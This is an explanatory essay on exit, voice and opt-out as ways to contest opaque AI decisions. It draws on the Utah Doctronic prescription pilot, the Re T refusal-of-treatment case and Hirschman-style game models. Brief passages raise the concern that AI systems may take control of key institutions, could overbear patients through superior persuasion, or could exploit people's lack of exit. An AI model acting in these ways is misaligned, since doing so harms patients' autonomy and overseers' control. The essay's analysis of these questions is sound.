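# Exit and opt-out as ways to contest AI decisions that people cannot argue with

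## What exit and voice mean when an AI decides

Exit and voice are the two main responses open to a person unhappy with a decision or service. *Exit* means leaving a relationship, service or authority. *Voice* means trying to change a decision by complaint, argument, appeal, protest or vote. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the pair in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) to explain how firms, organisations and states respond to their own decline. The distinction also applies to AI systems, which now make decisions about people who cannot follow the reasoning well enough to dispute it but may still be able to refuse the result, ask for another decider or leave.

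In one small example, a company called Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. It operates under a regulatory sandbox, in which the state sets aside certain rules so that a company can test a new technology. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lists the aims as reducing clinicians' workload and widening patients' access. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes the procedure. The patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks a drug from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, the software handles requests alone and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require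 it.

Suppose the software renews a patient's blood pressure drug, and she suspects her condition has changed since a doctor first prescribed it. She does not know which rules the software applied. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in the public materials to show that it has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors, but in 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. She cannot learn from either figure whether her own renewal was a mistake. But she can leave the pills at the pharmacy and book an appointment with her own doctor without winning any argument.

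An *AI delegate* is an AI system with authority to make decisions on behalf of people or about them. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI in medicine. At the first two levels, the software gives information and advice. At the third, it prepares an order that a human must authorise before it takes effect. Delegation begins at the fourth level, where the software acts within set bounds and nobody authorises the individual case at the time. At the fifth, it manages care adaptively. The last phase of the Utah pilot, as designed, involves delegation. At the first three levels, a patient can talk to a clinician who has at least nominally looked at her case and can answer for it, but under delegation there may be no such person.

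### Hirschman's framework

Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways kept performing badly when lorries competed with them, even for peanuts, a bulky crop that had to travel some 800 miles to the ports. By the usual economic reasoning, this competition should have forced the railways to improve. He argued that losing customers did the managers little harm because the public treasury covered the losses. The customers who switched to lorries were also the ones who would have complained most forcefully if they had been stuck with the railways.

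Economists had tended to treat exit as the natural remedy for bad service. Milton Friedman, for example, argued for school vouchers because they would let parents express their opinion of a school by taking their children out of it. Hirschman replied that speaking up is a more direct way to express an opinion. Political scientists, by contrast, had paid little attention to exit. Hirschman wanted to consider exit and voice together, along with *loyalty*, an attachment that keeps a dissatisfied member from leaving at once and so gives voice some time to work.

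A key claim of the framework is that easy exit can weaken voice. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), an essay reconsidering the book of the same title, cites a study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War. Socialist voting and labour militancy were much stronger in provinces with little emigration than in those that people were leaving in large numbers. The study attributed the difference to land tenure and the organisation of farming, so emigration may have been partly a result of the same conditions that limited protest. Hirschman also thought that the freedom to leave reduces protest only when people have somewhere they would be willing to go. Many Cubans could imagine living in Miami, but in a country like Japan, Hirschman thought, permission to emigrate would hardly reduce protest.

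In *Review Article*, the political philosopher Brian Barry (1974) objected to how the book set up the choice, because a dissatisfied person faces two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. The Utah patient can return to her doctor, with or without filing a complaint. She can also keep using the service while complaining about it, or take the pills and keep quiet, which is probably what most people do with most decisions. Barry also complained that loyalty was an "ad hoc equation-filler", a term loose enough to explain almost any outcome. Hirschman (2008) agrees with the main point in *Exit and voice*, a later dictionary entry that describes the two responses as "not mutually exclusive".

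Barry's correction is important for AI decisions because it accounts for people who neither leave nor speak. An operator that counts complaints and cancellations will record them as satisfied, when they may have no argument to offer and nowhere else to go.

### Why argument fails, and which kinds of voice survive

Most complaint procedures assume that people exercise voice by arguing. The objector points to a mistake or an omission, and the decider or a reviewer weighs the objection against the original reasons. This works only if the objector can find the weak step in the reasoning and somebody can tell whether the reply is any good. When the decider reasons far better than the objector, both requirements fail. She cannot follow the reasoning, so she cannot find the weak step. If she objects anyway, the system can probably produce an answer she cannot fault, whether or not the decision was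 right, because an able enough reasoner can build a plausible case for a bad conclusion. Losing the argument is therefore poor evidence that she was wrong. A human reviewer who is no better equipped than she is will be in the same position.

Nothing suggests that the Utah software has that kind of superiority. The patient there cannot argue with its decision because she sees neither the rules nor the data. The two situations feel alike to the person in them but call for different remedies. Disclosure would help the patient in Utah, but it would do much less for someone who could read the full explanation and still not understand it.

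Facts are a partial exception. The patient may know about a dizzy spell last week, or a second drug that she buys over the counter, and she can report these without out-reasoning anyone. Her report matters because, as the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Hirschman valued voice for much the same reason, since a complaint carries detail, while a customer who leaves in silence gives the supplier almost nothing to learn from. But the AI still judges how much the fact matters, and if it sets the fact aside, the patient has to argue with it again.

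Other forms of voice do not depend on argument. A bare demand ("I want a person to decide this") contains no premise to rebut. A protest gets its force from numbers and persistence, and a vote counts the same however good the voter's reasons are. People usually direct all of these at the operators of an AI system, who may be able to overrule it, rather than at the system itself.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protest by ChatGPT users against the withdrawal of the model GPT-4o. ChatGPT had become central to their work and study, so leaving was impractical. Many also saw the model as a companion that belonged to that platform, and moving it to another provider made no sense to them. Their remaining option was collective pressure. The case closely fits Hirschman's picture of loyalty, although a company, not an AI, made the decision they were fighting.

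Voting gives people a voice without requiring them to argue, but those who lose may still want an explanation. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of group decisions made with AI assistance, participants who could see how others had voted treated the vote as their main form of voice. Without such a display, many described the process as a black box, and some talked of rigging. But several participants did not accept majority support as a sufficient reason for a decision.

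Argument can fail even when both sides reason equally well, because one side may lack the authority to decide. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. Eleven of its 14 members had signed the letter, according to the state's reply, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state's AI office declined, as the law firm Hooper Lundy (2026) reported. The board could reason well about prescriptions, but it did not have the authority to make the decision.

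*Contestation* is the broader term for any act by which an affected person challenges a decision or withholds acceptance of it. It includes exit, which is attractive because a person can leave without proving anything. Hirschman later raised a serious doubt about exit. Where the seller knows far more than the buyer, as in medicine or with complex technology, he judged that neither exit nor voice was likely to protect the buyer adequately, and that public intervention or self-policing by sellers would be needed. Someone who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one will also have trouble telling when to leave. The doubt is strongest where the only reason to refuse is that the decision might be mistaken.

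People seem to want a way out for reasons other than correcting errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose, eight times each, between two imaginary hiring systems whose features varied independently. In this design, appeal is a form of voice, and requesting human evaluation from the outset is a form of exit. The right to have a human re-review a rejection raised the probability that a respondent chose a system by 15.6 percentage points, and the option of a human from the start raised it by 12.9. The value of both rights stayed nearly constant as the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected rose from 10% to 30%, whereas it should have increased if people wanted these rights only to correct errors. Accuracy also mattered, as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%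 raised that probability by 28.5 points. These were stated choices with no job at stake, and respondents weren't told how often a re-review succeeds, so some may have valued it as a remedy without adjusting for the error rate. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a sufficiently accurate system would make the right to refuse unnecessary.

### Three ways to refuse

*Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), a survey of research on Hirschman's framework, found the results somewhat disappointing and attributed this to the framework being more complex than it looks. It argued that researchers need to separate different aspects of exit before they can test claims about them. For AI decisions, the useful distinction is how much the person withdraws from.

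A person can decline a single decision. A patient who doesn't pick up a renewed prescription has refused only that renewal, and she may well use the service again next month. Declining stops an action that she would otherwise have to accept. It is much less useful when the decision is a denial, because declining a rejection doesn't get an applicant the job.

She can switch to another decider, human or artificial. The option of human evaluation gave job seekers this choice in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Switching suits denials as well as unwanted actions, because somebody else takes up the question. Its value depends on the new decider differing in a way that matters. Hirschman described customers who move between equally poor suppliers, each of which gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and so never notices the discontent. Two clinics that rely on the same model would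 give a patient that sort of choice. Switching also overlaps somewhat with voice, since an appeal to a human reviewer both asks for a changed decision and brings in a new decider.

A person can also leave the system altogether by closing her account, no longer applying to employers that screen by AI, or moving to another jurisdiction. This is exit in Hirschman's original sense, and it usually means giving up things she had no objection to. An *opt-out* is a narrower form of exit, in which a person declines one system or type of decision but stays in the wider service or society. Declining a decision and switching to a different decider are both opt-outs when the rest of the relationship continues.

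### What any refusal needs

A person can refuse in any of these ways only if they can separate the decision about them from decisions about other people, have a usable fallback, and can bear the consequences of refusing.

A patient who refuses a prescription renewal escapes the effect she objected to, and nobody else's treatment changes. Refusal offers no such escape from much of what algorithms do. *Digital Domination* (2025) observes that a person who deletes every social media account still lives under the politicians and laws that widespread social media use helped to bring about. A *non-excludable decision* is one whose effects reach everyone in a group, including those who refuse it. Such decisions resemble the public goods that, on Hirschman's account, people cannot fully leave.

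The *fallback* is what a person gets after refusing, which may be a human decision, another provider or nothing. It has to arrive in time and be acceptable, and a human fallback is not guaranteed to be good. Respondents in the hiring experiment wanted the human option even though nobody had told them how accurate the human would be. When the fallback is nothing, a person who refuses a decision she distrusts loses whatever the decision was about.

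*Exit cost* is everything a person loses or must endure by refusing or leaving. Hirschman admitted that in 1970 he had too readily assumed exit was costless. His example was a firm that spends time and money teaching a supplier what it needs and would have to pay again to teach another. Patients can face something similar. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's agreement relieves Doctronic of the usual duty to keep and provide each patient's medical record, so a patient who goes back to a doctor may have no proper account of the renewal to bring. The article also notes that a one-minute renewal most helps people without a car, time off work or a doctor nearby. These people also face the highest exit cost, because the obvious fallback is an appointment. A *nominal opt-out* is one that exists on paper but that costs, ignorance or a missing fallback keep people from using.

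Someone who meets all these conditions can protect herself, but whether she also changes anything depends on the decision-maker. A *credible exit* is one that would leave the person better off than staying on the present terms. *Dependence* is how much the decision-maker, or whoever runs it, loses when she leaves. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* builds a formal game from these two ideas. The Nigerian peanut shippers had a credible exit and used it, but the railway managers did not depend on them. Doctronic also depends little on any single patient in Utah, since it loses only a $4 fee when she goes back to her doctor.

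## Refusing a decision without giving reasons

A person can contest some decisions simply by refusing them, because they cannot go ahead without her acceptance. She can do this even if she has no argument, or only one that would be rebutted. Medical treatment, for example, normally requires the patient's consent, so a doctor may be right about every fact in the case and still not have permission to treat.

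### Bad reasons and no reasons

In *Re T (adult: refusal of medical treatment)* (1992), the Court of Appeal stated the English rule that a mentally capable adult may refuse treatment even if refusing may lead to her death, and whether her reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent".

The case was about whether Miss T had really refused a blood transfusion. She was 34 weeks pregnant when she went into hospital with pneumonia, a few days after a road accident. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness. The faith rejects blood transfusion, but Miss T had never joined it. After some time alone with her mother, she told a nurse that she did not want a transfusion. Staff assured her that she was unlikely to need one. A doctor said they could use other fluids, though these carried oxygen less well, and she signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. Her baby was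 stillborn after a Caesarean, and her own condition worsened so much that, but for her refusal, the intensive care consultant would have given her blood without hesitation. Her father and her boyfriend went to court. The judge allowed the transfusion, and the appeal judges agreed.

None of the judges rejected her reasons as bad. The trial judge found that she had validly refused blood in the circumstances she knew about, but that her refusal did not extend to a life-threatening emergency that nobody had described to her. On appeal, Lord Donaldson thought the evidence could also have supported a finding that illness and drugs had left her unable to decide, or that her mother's influence had overborne her will. A doctor may therefore ask whether a patient who refuses treatment had the capacity to decide, whether the decision was her own, whether she meant it to cover what has since happened,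 and whether it rested on a false assumption. Graver decisions require greater capacity, and doubt on these points counts in favour of preserving life. The wisdom of the refusal is not a separate test, although a very unusual choice can add to existing doubts about capacity.

This rule suits people who cannot out-argue an AI, because they can refuse without having to defend their refusal. If a patient has validly refused treatment and then loses consciousness, the Court of Appeal also does not let doctors treat her on the theory that she would have changed her mind. Likewise, an AI might predict, perhaps correctly, that a patient would agree if she understood more, but it would still lack her agreement.

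*Informed refusal*, the counterpart of informed consent, is the idea that a refusal counts only if the person has learned what she is turning down and what may follow. Lord Donaldson thought that English law, as it stood in 1992, would not require this for a refusal to be valid. The patient had to know "in broad terms the nature and effect" of the procedure. A doctor who told her too little might be negligent, but her refusal would still be valid. Misinforming her, or withholding something she had asked about, could invalidate it.

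The lower standard matters for opaque AI because, if a valid refusal required understanding the decision-maker's reasoning, nobody could refuse a decision they could not follow. The Utah patient can know in broad terms that software has renewed her blood pressure drug without a doctor looking at her case, and that stopping the pills may be dangerous. The rule on false assumptions would protect her too. If she refuses because the screen promises a human decision within a day, but no human is on duty, she has not chosen to go without a decision.

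She also needs to know there is an AI decision to refuse. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026), a review of legal and ethical problems, proposes that clinicians generally tell patients when AI meaningfully influences a diagnosis or choice of treatment, but not ask them to sign separately for every background algorithm.

### The right to refuse an AI diagnosis

Refusing treatment stops something from happening to the patient's body, whereas refusing to let an AI work out the diagnosis concerns how somebody else reaches a conclusion. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) discuss patients who object to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They doubt that this is much like refusing a test or a drug, and think it is closer to a patient's interest in knowing whether a trainee will take part in her operation. A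 right to refuse AI therefore needs an argument separate from the one for a right to refuse treatment.

Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, describe it as a right to insist that physicians alone make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, though not a right to avoid all equipment that contains AI. It is a moral claim. Neither EU nor Council of Europe law explicitly grants patients such a right, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* (2024). The two philosophers have defended it on several grounds, including the physician's role in helping patients to form and act on their own values, and the bias and opacity of AI systems. They now think that its best justification is political. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical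 machine learning systems to patients?*, sets out the political argument in order to criticise it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a right to act on rational concerns about the future.
2. A concern is rational if the person can explain consistently how society might end up in an undesirable state, and the explanation fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people.
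3. Some concerns about medical AI pass this test, for example that AI may outmatch physicians, that diagnosis may become a monopoly, or that AI systems may take control of key institutions.
4. Using AI on a patient without giving her a chance to refuse prevents her from acting on such a concern.
5. Patients therefore have a right to refuse.

Hatherley argues that the first premise is far too broad. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers hold down costs by controlling what treatment patients receive, but it is false, or at best wishful, to say that patients have a right to refuse it. This objection counts against an unlimited right to refuse, but leaves room for a limited one that gives way when honouring a refusal is too burdensome. Exempting one patient from an AI diagnosis may be far less burdensome than exempting her from managed care.

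The criticism also targets a strong version of the right, which covers any diagnosis that involves AI. A weak version covers only diagnosis and planning done entirely by an AI. People who face an AI delegate need only the weak version, and they can defend it without appealing to the future of society, by pointing out that no human has considered their case.

A right to act on a concern does not depend on the act succeeding. This answers a different doubt about the fourth premise, that one patient who insists on a physician does almost nothing to prevent a monopoly. One vote does almost nothing to decide a national election either, but people still have a right to vote.

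The second premise is the hardest to reconcile with refusing without reasons. If every patient had to show that her concern was rational, somebody would have to examine her beliefs, and a patient who objected on religious grounds or out of stubbornness might fail. The premise is better read as a justification for having the right, based on patients' rational concerns, than as a test for using it. Similarly, part of the case for universal suffrage is that citizens can judge how they are governed, but they don't have to prove this before they vote.

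Ploug and Holm have doubts about how much the right would achieve. A patient who refuses can avoid an inaccurate or biased diagnosis, but refusing does not correct the inaccuracy or bias. She also gives up whatever benefits the AI would have brought, and as those benefits grow, she may stop using the right. They prefer a right to a second opinion, which another, independent AI could provide. She would then keep the benefits, and a disagreement between the two systems would at least alert her to a possible error. However, if she cannot follow either system's reasoning, she has little basis for choosing between them and may still want to refuse both.

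Temsah and colleagues distinguish a patient's claim to keep AI away from her data or her case from a claim that the hospital must provide another route to care. They consider the first claim stronger, because the second requires staff, time and equipment, and they deny that a refusal automatically creates a right to a parallel service without AI. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Both positions can be correct, in which case a hospital could fully honour a patient's refusal and still leave her without another route to care.

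### Refusal as protection and as information

A refusal can protect the person who refuses and show the decision-maker that somebody did not want the decision, but it does not always do both. The Utah patient can avoid an unwanted renewal by not collecting the prescription, but the operator cannot tell from this whether she distrusted the software, forgot or could not afford the drug. A refusal that comes after the decision has taken effect may inform the operator without protecting anybody.

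Even a clearly recorded refusal carries little information. Suppose an AI delegate makes 1,000 decisions a month, and monthly refusals rise from 20 to 60. If nothing had changed and people refused independently, the count would be between about 11 and 29 in roughly 19 months out of 20. The 40 extra refusals are therefore good evidence that something changed, but they don't show whether the decisions got worse, a rumour spread or refusing got easier.

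Some invented figures show how much is hidden. Say that 40 of the first month's 1,000 decisions were faulty, and that people refused 26% of the faulty decisions and 1% of the sound ones. That makes about ten refusals of each kind. Any of three changes could then bring the total to 60:

- The number of faulty decisions rises to 200, while people spot them as well as before.
- A rumour leads 40 people to refuse who would otherwise have accepted, whatever the quality of the decision.
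- A simpler form triples refusals of both kinds, because people with doubts no longer give up halfway.

| What changed | Faulty decisions | Faulty and refused | Sound but refused | Faulty but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first month) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Decisions got worse | 200 | 52 | 8 | 148 |
| A rumour spread | 40 | 12 | 48 | 28 |
| Refusing got easier | 40 | 31 | 29 | 9 |

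An auditor who checked the 60 refused decisions would find 52 faulty ones if the decisions had got worse, 12 if a rumour had caused the rise in refusals, and 31 if a change of form had made refusing easier. The accepted decisions need checking as well. If the decisions got worse, 148 people have accepted a faulty one without objecting. If refusing got easier, that number has fallen from 30 to 9, so the rise in refusals is good news.

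This audit assumes somebody can recognise a faulty decision. If reviewers cannot follow the AI's reasoning, they will have to judge its decisions by what happened to people afterwards, such as hospital admissions, which takes longer and requires a fair comparison group. For quicker clues, the operator can check whether the rise followed a software update, a news story or a redesigned form. The effects of a rumour would probably show up among people who know each other, and perhaps at other providers whose software had not changed. To measure the effect of the form, the operator could keep the old version for a randomly chosen half of users. The explanations can overlap, since a rumour that the decisions have got worse may be true.

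Reasons would also help, as long as people can refuse without giving any. Temsah and colleagues recommend that clinicians record exactly which uses of AI a patient has declined and any reasons she gives, and that institutions monitor whether using or refusing AI leads to unequal outcomes.

An operator that cares only about revenue will respond to refusals when they cost it money, but a delegate that cares about the people it decides for can respond even if it loses nothing when they leave. It could suspend the kind of decision that people are refusing, pass those cases to a human, or ask what it has missed, since better reasoning alone might never reveal it. In *AI in medicine*, a lecture on patient autonomy, Holm (2024) points out that many medical decisions depend on the patient's preferences, while AI advice mostly relies on a fixed ranking of interests. A refusal may be the first sign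 that the ranking is wrong for a particular patient. An operator with worse motives could use the same refusal figures to make refusing harder, for example by lengthening the form.

### When people refuse what is good for them

If an AI makes better decisions than the people it serves, many of their refusals will be mistakes. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls this the "opt-out problem". He worries about a feedback loop in which the people least able to make good decisions reject the technology that would improve their decisions, fall further behind, and could end up as a "dystopian underclass". He still rejects coercion. He proposes improving people's understanding of science, possibly with AI's help, and predicts that the problem will fade because individuals eventually adopt most health and consumer technologies.

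The loop depends on the refusers being the people with the most to gain. The essay supports this by comparing them to anti-vaccine and Luddite movements, but gives no evidence about who refuses AI. Some refusers have good grounds. Temsah and colleagues note that patients from groups that are scarce in a model's training or test data may reasonably doubt that it works for people like them. Evidence of how the model performs for these patients would answer that doubt better than general lessons in science. The prediction that most people will come to accept AI can also be read less optimistically, since Ploug and Holm expect the same tendency to erode the right to refuse.

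In *Automation Rights* (2024), the law professor Orly Lobel goes further, proposing a right to demand AI, a duty to deploy it where it outperforms people, and sometimes a legal ban on human intervention. Lobel argues that lawmakers judge AI's failures in absolute terms, when they should compare AI with human decision-makers, who are also opaque and biased. Laws that require a human for high-stakes decisions may therefore reinforce irrational fears of the safer option. In experiments Lobel cites, patients were willing to give up better care to have a human decide. The paper's alternative model is aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot and their instruments are accurate enough.

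Much of this is compatible with a right to refuse. A patient who can demand an AI diagnosis has more choice, and a hospital that must offer one can still let her decline it. The conflict arises when the law forbids the human alternative or imposes AI on people who do not want it.

Better average performance doesn't settle that conflict. Some patients may prefer a human because they misjudge how accurate the AI is, and good information should change their minds. But part of the preference seems to have little to do with errors, as the experiment with American job seekers suggested. A patient who knowingly accepts somewhat worse care because she values having a person decide is not obviously irrational.

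The reply from autonomy doesn't depend on her choosing well. Holm argues that people's choices let them pursue a plan of life and partly make them who they are, and that overriding those choices fails to respect them as competent choosers. Many respondents in a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025), likewise thought that patients should be able to reject AI even when this was unwise. One warned that such patients, like people opposed to vaccines, might make their own care worse. Another wondered whether anyone could still refuse once AI routinely reported on scans and humans had lost the skill to do so.

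A doctor can respect a patient's refusal and still tell her it is a bad decision. The Court of Appeal allows strong persuasion as long as it does not overbear the patient's will. It will be harder to tell when persuasion has gone too far if the persuader is an AI that argues better than any doctor. It would probably be safer for the AI to explain once, clearly, what the patient stands to lose, and then accept her answer.

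### Refusing for a child or at someone else's risk

Autonomy gives people authority over their own lives, so it is a much weaker defence when somebody else bears the harm. The Court of Appeal confined its rule to adults and said that its recent decisions on treating children did not apply to adults. A parent who refuses on a child's behalf is exercising a responsibility to the child, so the parent's reasons matter.

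Suppose an AI reads a child's scan at night and recommends immediate surgery. The parents want a radiologist to look first, but none will arrive for six hours. If the condition can wait, the hospital can honour the refusal at little risk. If the child may die before morning, the parents' distrust of AI is not reason enough to wait. Many cases will fall in between, and if nobody at the hospital can assess the AI's reasoning, the doctors are no better placed than the parents to judge it. They can still ask how often the system has been right about similar children, which mistake would be harder to reverse, and whether another decider could look at the scan sooner. A court may be able to help even at short notice. In Miss T's case, a judge took a doctor's evidence by telephone and allowed the transfusion at 1.30 in the morning.

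Parental refusal is more complicated with older children, who may disagree with their parents. Yu describes adolescents who are receptive to AI when their parents or guardians are not, and asks who should decide when patients, families and clinicians disagree, but doesn't answer the question. A parent's unexplained refusal seems hardest to justify when it goes against both the teenager's wishes and the medical evidence. Parents have a better case if the teenager wants to rely on an AI with a poor record.

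Refusal can also endanger strangers. With autonomous vehicles, one of Lobel's main examples, a person who insists on driving when the software would be safer puts other road users at risk without their agreement. The essay cites an official estimate that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those crashes autonomous vehicles would avoid. If the evidence did show that they were much safer, there would be a good case for restricting human driving on public roads, much as the law already restricts drunk driving.

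Medical refusals usually affect other people less severely. A clinician who spends half an hour redoing the AI's work has half an hour less for other patients, and Temsah and colleagues accept that hospitals may take such demands into account. But if any burden on others could override a refusal, the right to refuse would disappear, because almost every refusal takes up somebody's time. It seems more reasonable to let a serious danger to others override a refusal, and to accept the ordinary demands on staff time as part of offering a choice.

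## When the threat of leaving changes what the decision-maker does

If a decision-maker would lose something when a person leaves, the prospect of her leaving may be enough to change the decision. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder worked out the conditions for this using a game between a citizen and a government. The government could also be a firm, a hospital or an AI delegate, so "ruler" can stand for any of them.

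### The game, move by move

The ruler has already taken something from the citizen, for example by raising a tax or cutting a service. This benefit is worth 1, and the game measures every other payoff against it. The citizen moves first and has three choices:

- She can leave. She gets *E*, the value of her exit, and the ruler keeps the 1 it took.
- She can stay and say nothing. She gets 0. The ruler keeps the 1 and also gets *L*, the value to it of her continued loyalty, which might consist of taxes, fees or votes.
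- She can demand the benefit back, which costs her *c* in time, effort or risk. If the ruler gives way, she ends up with 1 − *c* and the ruler with *L*. If it ignores her, she chooses again, between leaving with *E* − *c* and staying with −*c*.

Loyalty here means only that she stays, with none of the attachment that Hirschman had in mind.

Solving the game starts with the last move. A citizen whose demand has failed has already spent *c*, so that cost no longer affects her choice, and she leaves only if *E* is greater than 0. The ruler can foresee this. If *E* is 0 or less, she will stay either way, so the ruler ignores her and gets 1 + *L* instead of *L*. If *E* is greater than 0, she will leave if ignored, so the ruler compares the 1 it would keep with the *L* it would get by giving way.

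The ruler therefore gives way only if her exit is credible (*E* > 0) and it depends on her (*L* > 1). It depends on her if it values her loyalty more than what it took, so it may value her loyalty a good deal and still let her go.

Suppose that making a demand costs her 0.2.

| Exit payoff *E* | Value of her loyalty *L* | Ruler's payoff from giving way | Ruler's payoff from ignoring her | What happens |
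|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | She demands the benefit back and gets it |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | She leaves, and the ruler keeps the benefit |
| −0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | The ruler would ignore her, so she stays and says nothing |

When a citizen has a decent alternative and the ruler needs her, she gets 0.8 by speaking up, because the ruler gives way, but only 0.3 by leaving. If the ruler can do without her, she leaves at once, because making a demand first would only lose her 0.2, and the ruler's conduct doesn't change. A citizen with a bad alternative is in the worst position. The ruler values her loyalty as much as it did when it gave way, but it can safely ignore her because she would lose another 0.3 by leaving.

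A very good exit option can also stop people from using their power. If *E* were 0.9 and *L* were 1.5, the ruler would give in to a demand, but the citizen would do slightly better by leaving without making one. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* gives the example of wealthy parents who could force a public school to reform but send their children to a private one instead.

Voice in this game is only a demand, and no payoff depends on how good the reasons for it are. The ruler can give way while remaining certain that it was right. This is the model's most attractive feature for someone who cannot follow an AI's reasoning. She still has to know that she has lost something and roughly what she would get elsewhere. Neither is obvious when the decision is opaque, but both are easier to find out than whether the reasoning was sound.

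### A ruler that sees it coming

A dependent ruler has little reason to take something it will have to return. This is easiest to see in a version of the game without voice, where the ruler moves first. If the ruler takes nothing, the other player keeps her benefit and the ruler gets *L*. If it takes the benefit, she can only leave or put up with the loss.

If *E* is 0.3 and *L* is 1.5, taking the benefit drives her out and leaves the ruler with 1, while restraint is worth 1.5, so the ruler leaves her alone. If *L* were 0.6, the ruler would take the benefit and let her go. If *E* were −0.3, the ruler would take the benefit and she would stay. Adding voice back does not change who is safe as long as *E* is below 1. Above 1, she would leave even a ruler that showed restraint. A person with no complaints procedure and no argument can therefore be completely protected because she would leave.

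Such protection is hard to observe because people who have it never need to complain, and people with no exit don't bother to. Most observers thought the East German government was stable and fairly independent of its quiet population. Then, in May 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. Mass protests followed, and when the government eventually gave in to them, it showed that it had needed its citizens all along. The effect of exit is hard to isolate, however, because protest may also have come to look less dangerous. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, points out that the Soviet Union had failed to intervene in Poland and Hungary earlier that year.

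Counting complaints would be a less informative check on an AI delegate than comparing how it treats people who can easily leave with how it treats similar people who cannot.

Deterrence also requires the ruler to know, or at least suspect, that people would leave. Uncertainty on this point can help those who are stuck. Suppose 1,000 people each make the same demand of a ruler that values each person's loyalty at 1.5. It knows that 700 of them would leave if ignored, but not which 700. Giving way to everybody is worth 1,500 to it. Ignoring everybody is worth 1,450, made up of 700 from those who leave and 750 from the 300 who stay. It gives way, and 300 people who could never have carried out a threat get their benefit back. (With these payoffs, the ruler gives way whenever the share who would leave is above 1/*L*, or two-thirds here.)

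A ruler that could tell the two groups apart would do better still. It would give way to the 700, ignore the 300 and collect 1,800. An AI delegate with years of records on each person might be very good at telling them apart, and the 300 could then no longer pass as people able to leave. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* advises people without a credible exit to avoid revealing that they lack one. That advice is hard to follow when the decision-maker already knows a person's income, address and medical history.

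### When people have to organise first

The game assumes that a citizen or group of citizens can make a demand whenever doing so benefits them. In an earlier model by Gehlbach, people must first take on the burden of organising. Leaders and citizens divide a policy worth 1. If the citizens leave, each side gets a fallback payoff, and the two payoffs add up to less than 1, so both sides can gain from staying together. Unorganised citizens receive a take-it-or-leave-it offer worth exactly as much to them as leaving. Organised citizens bargain, and the two sides split the gain from staying together equally.

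In one example, organising costs the citizens 0.2, and each side would get 0.2 if the citizens left. The two sides therefore save 0.6 between them if the citizens stay. Citizens get 0.2 if they are unorganised and 0.5, before costs, if they are organised, so organising is worth its cost. If their exit option improves to 0.6, they get 0.6 without organising and only 0.7, before costs, with it, so they don't organise. They are still better off than before, when they had 0.3 after the cost of organising. The better exit option has improved their treatment but weakened their collective voice. If they had already been organised, it would have improved their bargaining position, which helps explain why scholars disagree over whether exit helps or harms voice.

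If the leaders' fallback had risen to 0.6 instead, organising would again gain the citizens only 0.1, so they would stay unorganised and get 0.2. People have less reason to organise when they know that their leaving would do the leaders little harm. Gehlbach's example is Russia in the 1990s, where workers often quietly put up with long wage delays. The delays were concentrated among employers that dominated their local labour markets and had little to fear from losing staff.

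Leaders in this model always gain by making it harder for people to organise, but blocking exit both helps and hurts them. It lets them offer people less, but also gives people more reason to organise. The East German state suppressed dissent while encouraging some of its loudest critics to move to the West. An AI company might similarly prefer to make accounts easy to close while providing no forum where dissatisfied users could find one another.

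Gehlbach assumes that people who would gain from organising manage to do it. Often they don't, because each would rather leave the work to somebody else. Having no way out may help them overcome this problem. If a government multiplies the price of water by five, nobody can stop buying water, and everybody knows that everybody else is equally stuck. Protest can then spread quickly, because people expect others to join. It may also work before it becomes a serious threat, since a government that does not know how much people will bear can learn from the first signs of unrest and back down. The friendships and local associations that help people organise also tend to grow in places that people rarely leave.

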